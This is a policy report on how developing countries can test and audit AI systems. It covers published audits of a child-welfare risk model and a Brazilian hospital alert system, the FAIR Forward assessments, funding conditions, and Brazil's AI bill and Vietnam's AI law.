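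More African AI bodies may follow. Nigeria's technology minister launched a "vision" for a National AI Trust in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*). The African Centre for Technology Studies has an AI institute that plans its own expert groups on safety (ScienceAfrica, *ACTS Launches AI Institute to Lead Responsible Innovation*). According to the same article, the first phase of the African Union's AI strategy covers governance and training in 2025 and 2026, and the second covers AI projects from 2028. The African Union therefore has little time left to include a continental institute in the first phase.

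Eswatini's centre is the most relevant of the new bodies to the idea of African countries sharing the work of testing. The national standards authority founded it with AICE Africa, which provides expertise in AI governance. The founders want to assess and certify AI systems and to build a laboratory to test them against local conditions. They also hope to make African businesses less dependent on foreign assessments, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

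A standards authority can issue a certificate that buyers recognise, which a university laboratory usually cannot. If the centre's tests proved reliable, a ministry in Lesotho or Malawi could ask suppliers for the Eswatini certificate without joining an institute or paying a subscription. But Eswatini is one of Africa's smallest countries and its laboratory is still a proposal, so other governments would want to see test results before they relied on a certificate.

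## Auditing systems already in use, at the request of development funders

A government can also have the AI that its hospitals and welfare offices already use examined, instead of setting up a safety institute. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, July 2026) argues that this work is more neglected, because institutes concentrate on frontier models while hardly anyone examines the software that scores children, hospital patients and welfare claimants. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the development banks, aid agencies and charities that pay for much of this software to make independent evaluation a condition of funding.

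The Eticas Foundation, the non-profit arm of the auditing company Eticas, published the paper. Most of its evidence comes from the company's own work.

### How few audits there are

Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. They found fewer than 20 published in ten years, and only 10 to 15 by their strictest definition. A 2024 paper by Sebastián Smart recorded 234 algorithms in the public sector in Latin America alone. Mantilla and Camacho (2026), of the campaign group Derechos Digitales, describe Latin American states using AI in health, justice, child protection and welfare.

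The few audits came about in different ways. In Argentina, university researchers studied the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the province of Salta, and found contaminated training data. A court ordered experts to examine a facial recognition system in the city of Buenos Aires that could legally be used only to find fugitives. They found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional. Three Indian audits tested commercial services that recognise faces or speech. Amnesty International tried to audit software that matches people's records for welfare decisions in the Indian state of Telangana, but was refused access.

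The count is imprecise, because Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not explain how they searched and seem to count each group of related assessments once. Eticas assessed 13 systems for a German aid programme, and GobLab, a laboratory at a Chilean university, has assessed more than a dozen public systems. Counted separately, these assessments alone would bring the total above 25. The comparison with the 234 algorithms is also doubtful, because nobody knows how many of them are still in use. But even 50 audits would be very few for regions where most of the world's people live.

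### What safety institutes do about systems in use

Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate the case when they claim that no safety institute is designed to look at systems already in use. Singapore's institute has published guidance on testing whole systems instead of models, India's is funding a benchmark for bias in farming advice, and Kenya's draft policy would have its planned institute check high-risk systems. But these examples fall well short of an audit of, for example, a welfare system that a government uses to make decisions about people, and no institute appears to have published such an audit.

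The gap is therefore real, but it results from choices about what institutes should do. A country founding one in 2026 could make audits the institute's main job.

They also describe the International AI Safety Report as the first report of the institutes' network, and treat its omission of audits in poorer countries as evidence of the network's priorities. But governments commissioned the report at Bletchley, a year before the network first met, so it was not the network's. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own reference list credits it to the scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, with Britain's science department as publisher. The British institute belonged to that department at the time, which may explain the confusion.

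### A child-welfare model with a score of 0.94

In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to find children who might need protection. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the work never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarise the findings without naming the country, and outsiders cannot check their summary against the full report.

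The model uses 280 variables about the child, parents, siblings and household, drawn from seven official sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Every month the model ranks children by risk, and the system suggests an alert for the top 5 per cent. Childhood offices in pilot municipalities use the lists to decide which children to look at first.

The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. Its headline score was 0.94 on the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks people. If someone picks at random one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model gives the separated child the higher risk in 94 of 100 such pairs. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

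The share of alerts that are correct depends on how the model performs at the cut-off that triggers an alert, though a busy caseworker could easily assume it is 94 per cent. At that cut-off, the model caught 73 per cent of the children who were actually separated. The table applies that rate, the 5 per cent cut-off and the figure of 3 in 1,000 to all 3.9 million children in the data.

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
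|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,500 | 186,500 | 195,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,200 | 3,701,800 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

The model wrongly flags fewer than 5 per cent of the children who stay with their families, but there are so many of these children that only about 4 per cent of its flags are correct.

These figures are rough because they come from applying the rates in the model's test data to the whole population. Some groups of children were missing from that data, and the real lists went only to the pilot municipalities.

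The 0.94 score does not depend on how rare separations are. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that rarity inflates it, but a model that ranked children equally well would still score 0.94 if a third of all children were separated, and most of its flags would then be correct. Eticas recommended giving caseworkers the 73 per cent figure instead. This would warn them about the children the model misses, but they would also need to know that about 96 flags in 100 are wrong.

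Whether 4 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after the system flags a child. A flagged child is about 15 times as likely as the average child to enter a separation programme. The list could therefore help an office that wants to offer support but can visit only one family in 20. The list would be dangerous if caseworkers treated a flag as evidence against the parents.

Separation is also a poor measure of harm. The developers considered five possible targets and chose separation, which the model could predict best. Many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without entering such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears about them. A model trained on the agency's past decisions will tend to miss the children the agency missed.

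Eticas also found that the model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom have no national identity number and are probably missing from the records. Indigenous children received higher predicted risks than others, even though the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times more likely to be rated high-risk. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, which led Eticas to call the model a poverty detector.

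These differences do not prove that the model was wrong about any group. Poor children may enter separation programmes more often, and the summary does not give separate error rates for rich and poor children. But leaving out indigenous status did not remove the difference, and it made it harder to monitor.

The most serious fault was that every month the system scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children whose records lacked information about their parents, although the developers had trained and tested the model without either group. Explaining this fault takes no statistics, and a competent official who examined the system could have stopped it in an afternoon.

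### Robot Laura: a hospital audit that anyone can read

The other main case is public. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) is an Eticas audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting dangerously worse. The system had analysed more than 8.6 million consultations in 40 hospitals and clinics. The bank says the developer took part voluntarily.

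The model estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital from five sets of vital signs taken over 24 hours and the patient's age, sex, ward, room and length of stay. Each hospital's medical staff choose the cut-off at which the system raises an alert. In the audited hospital the cut-off was 6.9 per cent, so the system was meant to flag many patients who would survive.

The developer gave the auditors 2,874 patient records from one hospital in southern Brazil, all from 2020. The auditors removed seven patients who were under 18. Among the rest, the system predicted death for 31.2 per cent of men, of whom 17.4 per cent died, and for 26.2 per cent of women, of whom 12.3 per cent died. It missed about 5 per cent of deaths among men and 6 per cent among women.

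The audit also divided the patients by age.

| Patients | Deaths | Flags | Flagged patients who died | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 20 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 1 (5.0%) |
| Women 18–39 | 12 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| Men 40–59 | 60 | 102 | 58 (57%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| Women 40–59 | 52 | 114 | 48 (42%) | 4 (7.7%) |
| Men 60 and over | 155 | 290 | 146 (50%) | 9 (5.8%) |
| Women 60 and over | 122 | 256 | 116 (45%) | 6 (4.9%) |

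The auditors concluded that the system underestimates the risk to women aged 18 to 39, and recommended that hospitals warn their staff. Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeat this conclusion, but the figures hardly support it. The higher rate of missed deaths among these women comes from a single patient, and would have been zero if the system had flagged her.

The auditors also wrongly took the low share of correct flags as a sign that the system underestimated risk. A low share suggests overestimated risk, and on the whole the system did overestimate it, predicting 28 deaths among these women when 12 died. The auditors should have warned instead that frequent false alarms may lead nurses to stop taking alerts about young women seriously.

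The system missed four of 52 deaths among women aged 40 to 59, compared with two of 60 among men. The difference could be real or due to chance. Records from all 40 hospitals would probably show which.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be successes. The hospital was already using the system, so if an alert brought a doctor in time to save a patient, the data would record the alert as a false alarm. Separating these cases from real mistakes would require comparing similar wards with and without the system. An earlier study of 60 patients, which the auditors cite, found no significant change in how quickly patients received antibiotics after a hospital introduced Laura, but the average time to attend to a patient fell from 305 to 280 minutes.

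The findings on privacy and training are less open to dispute. The system's displays identified patients by a code but showed it with details such as the bed number, so patients were easy to identify. Staff also learned too little about how accurate the system was for different groups. The auditors recommended better anonymisation, regular security checks and a plain description of the model for staff and patients.

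The error about young women is a good argument for publishing audits, because anyone who reads Portuguese can check the conclusion against the auditors' tables. People outside the institutions involved can't check the child-welfare audit this way, and a similar mistake there might affect far more people.

### Thirteen lighter assessments

Eticas did its African and Asian work with GIZ, Germany's state-owned development agency. *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme behind that work, FAIR Forward. It ran from 2019 to 2026 with money from the German development ministry, and had partners in Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. Between 2022 and 2026 Eticas assessed 13 AI systems for the programme, including cashew disease detection in Ghana, landslide warnings in Rwanda and a Ugandan chatbot that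 summarises public-sector auditors' reports.

*Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The assessors first collect documents and ask the developers for a short description of the model. They agree on the main risks in a call of 30 to 45 minutes. The assessors then hold a session of 90 to 120 minutes with the developers, outside experts and preferably some of the people who will use the system. Afterwards, they write a report that recommends changes. The two meetings take less than three hours in total, not counting the preparation and the report.

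One system the assessors examined estimates coffee yields in Uganda from farmers' photographs. They suspected that its data would favour farmers who own smartphones and regions with more advanced farming. They recommended including more women and anonymising the farmers' records before publication. Both changes are easy to make while a team is still collecting data.

An AI farming adviser for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar had different weaknesses. Its developers had checked its answers carefully and had people review sensitive topics, but they had no plan for AI incidents and no organised defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in ordinary text. Several organisations supplied the data, models and services, so it was also unclear who would be responsible if a farmer lost a crop by following bad advice.

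The assessments are closer to design reviews than to crash tests for cars, the comparison made in BMZ's *Ethical crash test for AI*, an article from the German development ministry. When the assessors examined the first seven systems in 2023, most were still preparing data, so there were few effects on users to measure. Martín Zamorano and colleagues say the assessments are not audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard agree, although they describe the 13 systems as deployed.

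FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned* (2026) reports that assessments worked much better when they began before the developers had built the system. For example, an AI tool designed mainly for large farms may not work on small ones, and developers who notice this too late may be unable to correct it.

What happens after an audit is less certain. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found the teams willing to cooperate, but a team that followed every recommendation received no certificate, no advantage in public tenders and no better access to funding. Small organisations may also be unable to afford the recommended changes. FAIR Forward describes one system that its supplier maintained for free after the contract ended, until it shut down in a disorderly way. An assessment before launch would not protect users from such a shutdown, though a contract that paid for maintenance might.

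### Evaluation as a condition of the money

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the shortage of audits on a lack of demand. They argue that people would train to do audits if funders required them, but that no major funder of AI in poorer countries currently does. The World Bank's environmental and social rules for its loans do not mention AI.

The proposed change would fit into five clauses of a grant or loan agreement. The recipient would have to accept an independent evaluation from design through to use, paid for from the project budget. Systems with more power over people would get a stricter evaluation. The evaluators would study effects on people, with help from local experts and the communities concerned. The funder would include AI risks in its ordinary checks on applicants and projects. Everyone would agree in advance to publish the results. Finally, funders would pay for tests and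 data that work with any company's model. A government could put the same clauses in its own contracts.

The clause on publication is the most important. Without it, another funder could pay for a good audit and never release it. Even a legal duty to publish may not be enough if it is easy to avoid, as New York City found with its law on hiring software.

Medicine has an encouraging precedent. In 2005, medical journals began to require researchers to register their trials in advance, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. The share of large, publicly funded heart trials that reported a benefit fell from 57 per cent before registration became compulsory to 8 per cent afterwards. Other things may also have changed, but the fall suggests that researchers had been choosing flattering results. An AI supplier can likewise advertise a score of 0.94 and leave out the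 false alerts.

Bank lending is a weaker precedent. Since 2003, banks that follow the Equator Principles have required borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say this requirement created a new profession in poorer countries, but they give no figures on whether the projects did less damage.

### How far funders' influence reaches

A foreign funder's conditions would cover little of the AI that the Brazilian or Indian government buys. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that a few funders back most of the important AI in poorer countries, but their own figures suggest that this isn't true of the larger countries. They estimate that funders spend $350–600 million a year on AI for development. Brazil's national AI plan alone commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, or some $850 million a year, and India's AI mission has $1.25 billion.

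Funders have far more influence in a country like Malawi or Rwanda, where foreign money may pay for a large share of new digital services. Even there, they cannot attach conditions to systems they did not pay for, and these may be the systems that most need an audit. Examples include police cameras bought from a foreign company and a private bank's lending software.

Cost should not be a serious obstacle. If funders reserved 2 per cent of their AI spending for evaluation, they would have $7–12 million a year. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call their own audits cheap but give no prices. Even at $100,000 each, the money would pay for 70 to 120 audits a year, several times as many as Galdon Clavell and Magaard found for the past decade.

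Some funders already pay for evaluation without making it compulsory. allAfrica's *A $3.7m Initiative Launches to Advance Ethical Ai in Africa and Asia* describes a new alliance that is part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's charitable arm, to evaluate the effects of AI. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, co-founded the alliance. Such trials could show whether a system like Laura saves lives, but projects that expect bad results are unlikely to volunteer for them.

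The Inter-American Development Bank already thinks audits should be required for systems that directly affect people's welfare. Early Warning System's *QuantilAI* lists an active project of the bank on algorithmic auditing in Colombia. The bank could go further by putting the requirement in its loan agreements.

### Who would control the audits

The child-welfare case shows the main weakness of relying on funders. The institution that prompted the audit had also paid for the system, and the report was never published. A development bank is unlikely to want to announce that it helped build a system that in effect detects poverty, and it may also want to stay on good terms with the ministry. The duty to publish should therefore apply to the funder as well as the recipient. The auditor could also send the report directly to parliament or a data protection authority, which would make it harder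 to suppress.

Auditing firms would get more business if audits were compulsory. Eticas sells audits, and the paper discloses that Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors. Their claim that every system they examined had important faults is also what one would expect from a company paid to find faults. These interests are no reason to dismiss the findings, especially where the figures are public, but funders should choose auditors through open competition and pay a second team to repeat some of the work.

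Another objection is that foreign funders' conditions reflect their own priorities. A ministry that urgently needs a loan may accept an audit of gender bias when it would have preferred to know whether the system works without electricity. Fewer start-ups joined one FAIR Forward programme because it required them to make their software open-source. FAIR Forward now advises funders to help companies meet such aims instead of excluding those that cannot. It still wants ethics assessments to be compulsory for large AI projects, with enough local expertise to keep the burden reasonable.

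Galdon Clavell and Magaard anticipate part of this objection by insisting that local people learn to do the audits and keep that ability. Funders could make this more likely by requiring a local lead auditor and letting the government add its own questions. If the same few foreign firms won all the contracts, poorer countries would depend on outsiders for audits as well as AI.

Chile has made some progress towards a local alternative. According to Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*, GobLab introduced its project on fair and transparent algorithms in 2020, and its director discussed funding with the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory. The project started with public procurement. A Chilean university leads the work, though foreign money may help pay for it.

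National audit offices could do more to audit AI systems already in use. Most countries have an office that checks government spending, and it can often demand documents that a university or charity would never see. The Swiss Federal Audit Office has written a guide to examining AI in the federal administration, for use alongside ordinary audit methods. An audit office in a poorer country would need to hire or train a few people who understand data, and a development bank could pay for them. The office would also need some independence from ministers, which not every audit office has.

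### When one company supplies the model

Funders can also create problems that auditors discover too late. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries. Programmes will receive grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the ambition but fear that many new services will depend on a single commercial model. The services would be evaluated on Anthropic's own benchmarks, and nobody knows what they would cost to run once the credits end.

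This is a prediction about a new partnership, whose terms may leave programmes free to use other models. But a clinic's developers have little reason to test other models if they receive free access to one. Three years later, the health ministry might face a bill it cannot pay, or find that the company has replaced the model with one that handles local languages differently.

Independent evaluation would help if the evaluators' tests worked with any model. For example, a ministry might use a chatbot to tell pregnant women when to go to a clinic. Evaluators could test how well it works with a few hundred questions in Chichewa, with answers that midwives have approved. The ministry would own the questions and could put them to a cheaper or open-weight model to see whether it was safe to switch. The questions would cost little compared with the chatbot.

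Such an audit would not reveal whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a bank. Midwives and data auditors lack the skills to test for that, and their questions would be about pregnancy. A country that spent its whole budget on audits would still need the few specialists who can act on the results of other countries' tests of frontier models. The auditors could make the specialists' job much easier by keeping a list of which model each public service uses.

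## Brazil and Vietnam: testing duties in law, with support for industry

A legislature can require audits of almost any AI system in the country, including those that private banks and hospitals buy with their own money, whereas a development bank can require them only for the systems it pays for. India relies mainly on existing laws, but Vietnam now has a general AI law with testing duties, which require a system to be assessed before or during its use. Brazil has been working on a similar law since 2023. Brazil and Vietnam also support the companies they want to regulate.

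### Brazil: a bill without a final vote

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where it stalled. In June 2026 the Chamber's president said that deputies were still working on the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). If the deputies change the text, it has to go back to the Senate. As of July 2026, the bill's assessment duties were not yet in force.

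The Senate's version would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by the state, and impose extra duties on high-risk ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a welfare benefit. Organisations responsible for high-risk systems would have to carry out algorithmic impact assessments describing the foreseeable risks, how likely and serious they are, and what has been done to reduce them. The data protection authority would coordinate supervision, while sector regulators kept responsibility for their own fields. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation.

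Developers of general-purpose models would have duties of their own. The bill also provides for simpler requirements for small companies and for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products for a limited time under supervision and relaxed rules.

The strongest objections concerned social media. Shortly before the vote, the senator in charge of the text took systems that recommend posts off the high-risk list because opposition senators and technology companies objected. Digital rights groups had wanted those systems to stay on the list. The change probably helped the bill pass the Senate, but it exempted one of the most widely used kinds of AI from the strictest duties.

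Other Brazilian institutions have acted in the meantime. Startupi notes that companies already had to meet strict, immediate demands from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign. In June a committee of deputies approved a separate bill on consumers' rights, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would give people a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits to combat algorithmic discrimination. It is narrower and may be easier to pass, but approval by one committee is only an early step.

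The government is spending money on AI without waiting for a law. Its national plan allocates about 23 billion reais ($4.25 billion) for 2024 to 2028, including nearly 14 billion for innovation in business and about 103 million, or 0.45 per cent of the total, for regulation and governance.

That share may make oversight look more neglected than it is, since supercomputers cost more than inspectors, and the central bank and other regulators have their own budgets. The sum comes to about 20 million reais a year, which would pay for 50 specialists at 400,000 reais each if the government spent it on nothing else, so Brazil could afford a small testing team without taking money from the rest of its plan.

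### Vietnam's list of 46 systems

Vietnam moved faster than Brazil. Its National Assembly adopted the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. Decree 142, which contains the detailed procedures, followed on 1 May. VGP, the government's news service, provides an English translation of the law in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

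The law places most duties on the "provider", meaning whoever puts a system on the market or into use under their own name. Before launch, the provider must classify the system as high, medium or low risk. A high-risk system can significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or public interests and national security. A medium-risk system can mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk.

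Providers of medium- and high-risk systems must prepare a file explaining the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. If they are unsure, they can ask the ministry for guidance. A "deployer", the law's term for an organisation that uses the system, can rely on the provider's classification unless it changes the system in a way that creates new risks.

Vietnam's law defines high risk broadly, but the strictest duties apply only to systems on a list issued by the prime minister, as the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins explains in *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Lawmakers settled on this limit while drafting the law. They also dropped proposals for an independent National AI Committee and left oversight to the government, led by the science ministry, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The list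 gives companies certainty, but a dangerous system that is not on it escapes the assessment until the prime minister adds it.

The list took effect on 15 August 2026. The table counts the entries in *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), from the legal database LuatVietnam.

| Sector | Listed systems | Must have outside certification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
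| Transport | 31 | 0 | Driverless vehicles |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 4 | Stopping benefits on suspicion of fraud |
| Education | 3 | 0 | Marking official examinations |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | 0 | Approving loans without a credit officer |
| Courts | 1 | 1 | Biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |
| Total | 46 | 6 | |

Of the 31 transport systems, 25 concern aviation, including software that allocates boarding gates. Health has only two entries, both for surgical robots, and hiring software is not listed. It seems odd to regulate gate allocation more strictly than software that diagnoses cancer.

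Most entries on Vietnam's list also apply only if the AI acts without a person's approval. This would exclude many systems that auditors have found reason to worry about. The list would not cover Robot Laura, because it only warns hospital staff, or the Latin American model that ranks children for caseworkers.

A separate rule partly fills this gap. Public agencies must write an impact assessment for any AI system that significantly affects human rights, social equality or public interests, whether or not it is on the list, and publish it without secrets or personal data. A childhood office using the ranking model would presumably have to do this. But the office would be assessing its own system, and the rule covers only state management and public services, so it would not apply to a private employer.

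Four of the six systems that need outside certification make decisions about ethnic minorities and religious groups. One infers people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them. An outside check is better than none, but a civil liberties lawyer would probably question whether the state should be allowed to use such a system at all. The assessors must be independent, but they also need state registration or recognition, and a state agency will usually be using the system they examine.

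### What the assessment covers

A listed system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes into use and again after any significant change. The assessor checks whether the provider has met the duties in Article 14 of the law. The provider must manage risk, use data of suitable quality, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. It must also inform users about the system and deal with incidents.

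These requirements mainly cover how a company works. Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy and does not require separate error rates for men and women, or for speakers of Vietnamese and minority languages. A company could therefore have excellent records for a system that often makes mistakes. Technical standards could fill the gap, because the assessment must follow them where they exist. In June 2026, Tilleke & Gibbins noted that the government had not yet issued guidance on assessment methods.

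For 40 of the 46 systems, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire a registered body. The provider then publishes the results on a national AI portal. The ministry inspects high-risk systems periodically and whenever it sees signs of a violation, and inspectors can demand logs and training data. If they find a false declaration, they can order a new classification or suspend the system.

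The government opened the portal on 28 August, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), almost six months after the law took effect. The portal could become very useful to testers because few countries have a public record of the AI in use. But the record will have gaps, because the law does not apply to AI used only for defence and security. Viet An Law, another law firm, notes that systems for the internal work of Communist Party and political bodies need not be listed either.

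Providers must report a serious incident, such as a death or a major breach of privacy, to the authorities within 72 hours, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026). The reports will help Vietnam's inspectors only if they can investigate them, but even a count of incidents by type would help the government decide what to add to its list.

The law leaves the size of fines to a later decree, but its rule on compensation may matter more. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the provider. The law encourages both to buy insurance. Insurers will want to know how often a system fails before they set a premium, so this rule could lead to more real testing than the assessment does.

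### Foreign suppliers and general-purpose models

A foreign company that provides a listed system must have a legal contact in Vietnam. If the system needs outside certification, the company must also have an office or an authorised representative there. These modest requirements give a regulator someone to question.

The law is much weaker on general-purpose models and places no special duties on their developers. Decree 142 requires AI systems to be classified, but it covers a model only when the model is part of a particular system, according to index.vn. If an American company releases a model that is unusually good at hacking, no provision requires anyone to test it for that ability before Vietnamese people start using it.

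The definition of a provider also shifts responsibility to local firms. A company in Hanoi that builds a product on a foreign model and sells it under its own name becomes the provider, even though it can't see the foreign developer's training data. If the product is on the list, the company has to vouch for that data as far as its technical capacity allows. That limit gives it some protection, but the developer, which knows much more, has fewer duties. The Brazilian Senate's approach, which also puts duties on the model's developer, is fairer to small companies if Brazil can enforce it against a developer abroad.

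### Help for small companies

Vietnam's law combines these duties with a long list of benefits. The state will help start-ups and small and medium-sized companies pay for assessments, and will provide free model documents, self-assessment tools, training and advice. A two-person company could start from a template instead of hiring a lawyer, which might save it more money than a grant would.

The law also offers vouchers that small companies and research groups can spend on computing power, shared data, Vietnamese and minority-language models, testing platforms and technical advice. This is a good way to support testing, because a voucher can pay for testing a product as well as building it. A company short of money will be tempted to spend the whole voucher on building, which the government could prevent by reserving part of each voucher for testing.

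Vietnam's National AI Development Fund will support infrastructure, research, companies and training. The science ministry is to set it up in 2026–27, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*. The law lists the fund's sources of money, including the state budget and donations, but gives no amount. The fund's purposes include the "management" of AI, but its five spending priorities do not mention inspectors or test laboratories. The science ministry will both inspect AI companies and run a fund to help them grow. An independent committee might have reduced this conflict of interest, which India also has.

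Decree 142 creates a sandbox with three levels. Regulators can accept the results of a sandbox trial as an assessment or use them to reduce a company's other duties. *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (Viet Nam News, October 2026) reported that Vietnamese generative AI systems meeting the conditions could take part and would have legal protection during the trial. The exemptions apply only within the approved trial, and VCI Legal stresses that a place in the sandbox is not a licence to sell the product.

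Level 3 covers the riskiest trials, such as those that use sensitive personal data or connect to critical computer systems. Companies must apply to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry has experience in computer security, but some small companies may prefer not to show it their data.

### One credit-scoring product in two countries

Suppose a ten-person company makes software that predicts from bank records and phone bills whether someone will repay a loan. It sells the software to a bank. In Vietnam this would be an ordinary product, since many banks there already use AI for credit scoring and loan appraisal, according to VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking*. The government's AI strategy promotes automated scoring that draws on customer records, open data and data from third parties, the State Bank of Vietnam reports.

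The product is high-risk in Vietnam only if it makes the final decision on the loan, the bank acts on that decision without a credit officer's independent approval, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank.

If an officer approves each loan, the company's software is not high-risk. It is probably not medium-risk either, since borrowers who never deal with the software cannot mistake it for a person. The company would then have no duty under the AI law to assess it. An officer's approval can be a safeguard, but an officer who handles 100 applications in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each and will often accept the software's score. The bank could avoid the strictest duties by adding such an officer, even though its decisions might hardly change.

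Small loans are also exempt from assessment. A threshold is reasonable, because wrongly refusing a small loan does less damage than wrongly refusing a large one. But lenders have the most reason to fully automate small loans, because an officer's time costs too much relative to the interest. The borrowers least likely to benefit from an assessment of the software may therefore be those most likely to get a decision from software alone, such as a market stallholder who borrows enough for a week's stock.

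If the bank uses the product for large automated loans, the company has to classify the product, prepare its files, assess itself or pay a registered body to do so, and publish the result on the portal. The deadline is 1 September 2027 if the product was in use before 15 August 2026, but 1 March 2027 if it launched in October 2026.

A useful assessment would compare the software's predictions with what borrowers repaid, separately for women, rural customers and other groups. The company has repayment records only for people who received loans, so it can identify borrowers who defaulted despite a favourable prediction, but not refused applicants who would have repaid. The bank could fix this by lending small sums to a random sample of refused applicants. It would lose some money to bad debts, and Article 14 does not require such lending.

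The State Bank may add its own duties. It has drafted rules on AI for lenders, payment companies and credit information companies, and expected to issue them in 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). If these rules cover credit scores that an officer approves, they could matter more to the company than the AI law.

In Brazil, the same company already has duties under the general data protection law of 2018. A person refused a loan by software alone can ask for a review of the decision, whatever the size of the loan. If the company cites trade secrets and won't explain its criteria, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. These rights apply only after a decision and usually depend on a complaint, so a fault that affects thousands of people may go unnoticed if none of them suspects it. The consumer bill that the committee approved in June would strengthen these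 rights by requiring a person to be available for the review.

The AI bill would add a check before launch if credit scoring is on the final high-risk list. The original 2023 draft listed credit scoring, but the company can't be sure what the deputies will decide. The company could measure its error rates for different groups now. It would need these figures under almost any version of the law, and a cautious bank might ask for them anyway.

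Brazil's older data protection law offers small borrowers a remedy that Vietnam's AI law does not, even though Vietnam has the more demanding AI law on paper.

### Who would do the testing

Vietnam's law relies on qualified assessors. In May 2026 VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations the government had licensed, and advised providers of high-risk systems to be particularly careful. If the government has licensed none, a company that needs outside certification cannot launch lawfully, and one that can assess itself has no licensed organisation to turn to for help.

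The list may also be too short to support a profession of outside assessors. Only six kinds of system require an outside assessment, and the likely customers for most of them are state agencies. A private firm would hesitate to hire and train data specialists for so few contracts. The subsidies for small companies could increase demand, since a provider allowed to assess itself might hire an outside assessor if the state covered most of the bill. Brazil would face the same problem if its final law let companies do most assessments themselves.

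Existing regulators are the most realistic testers for much of the list. Aviation authorities already employ engineers and have long demanded evidence, and more than half of Vietnam's high-risk systems concern aviation. Central banks supervise lenders in both countries and can order them to hand over data. These regulators already have authority, but would need to hire a few people who understand AI.

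Foreign certificates could help with some imported products. Vietnam's law encourages cooperation with other countries on recognising assessments, and a surgical robot tested in Germany should work much the same way in Hanoi. But a German certificate would be little evidence of how a credit model performs on Vietnamese farmers or how a benefits system works for the Hmong, because those assessments need local data and people who understand it.

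A small institute could do the remaining work without certifying every system. Ten specialists could write the missing test methods, train staff at the central bank and the health ministry, and repeat a random sample of the self-assessments published on the portal. Companies would take more care if they knew that someone might check their figures. The same specialists could follow other countries' tests of general-purpose models, a task Vietnam's law assigns to no one. A ministry with the power to suspend a system could act on their findings, an advantage the British institute lacks.

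## Whether testing duties slow innovation and adoption

Lawmakers in Vietnam and Brazil expect testing to burden business, so Vietnam helps small companies pay for assessments and Brazil's AI bill would give them simpler duties. A stronger version of this worry is that a poor country has to choose between testing AI properly and getting its benefits soon.

The case for such a trade-off starts with fixed costs. A test costs much the same whether a product has a thousand users or a million, so it burdens small firms most. A $20,000 test would take 0.02% of a bank's revenue of $100 million, but 20% of a start-up's revenue of $100,000. Testing also delays the product's benefits, and it takes skilled engineers, who are scarce, away from improving the software.

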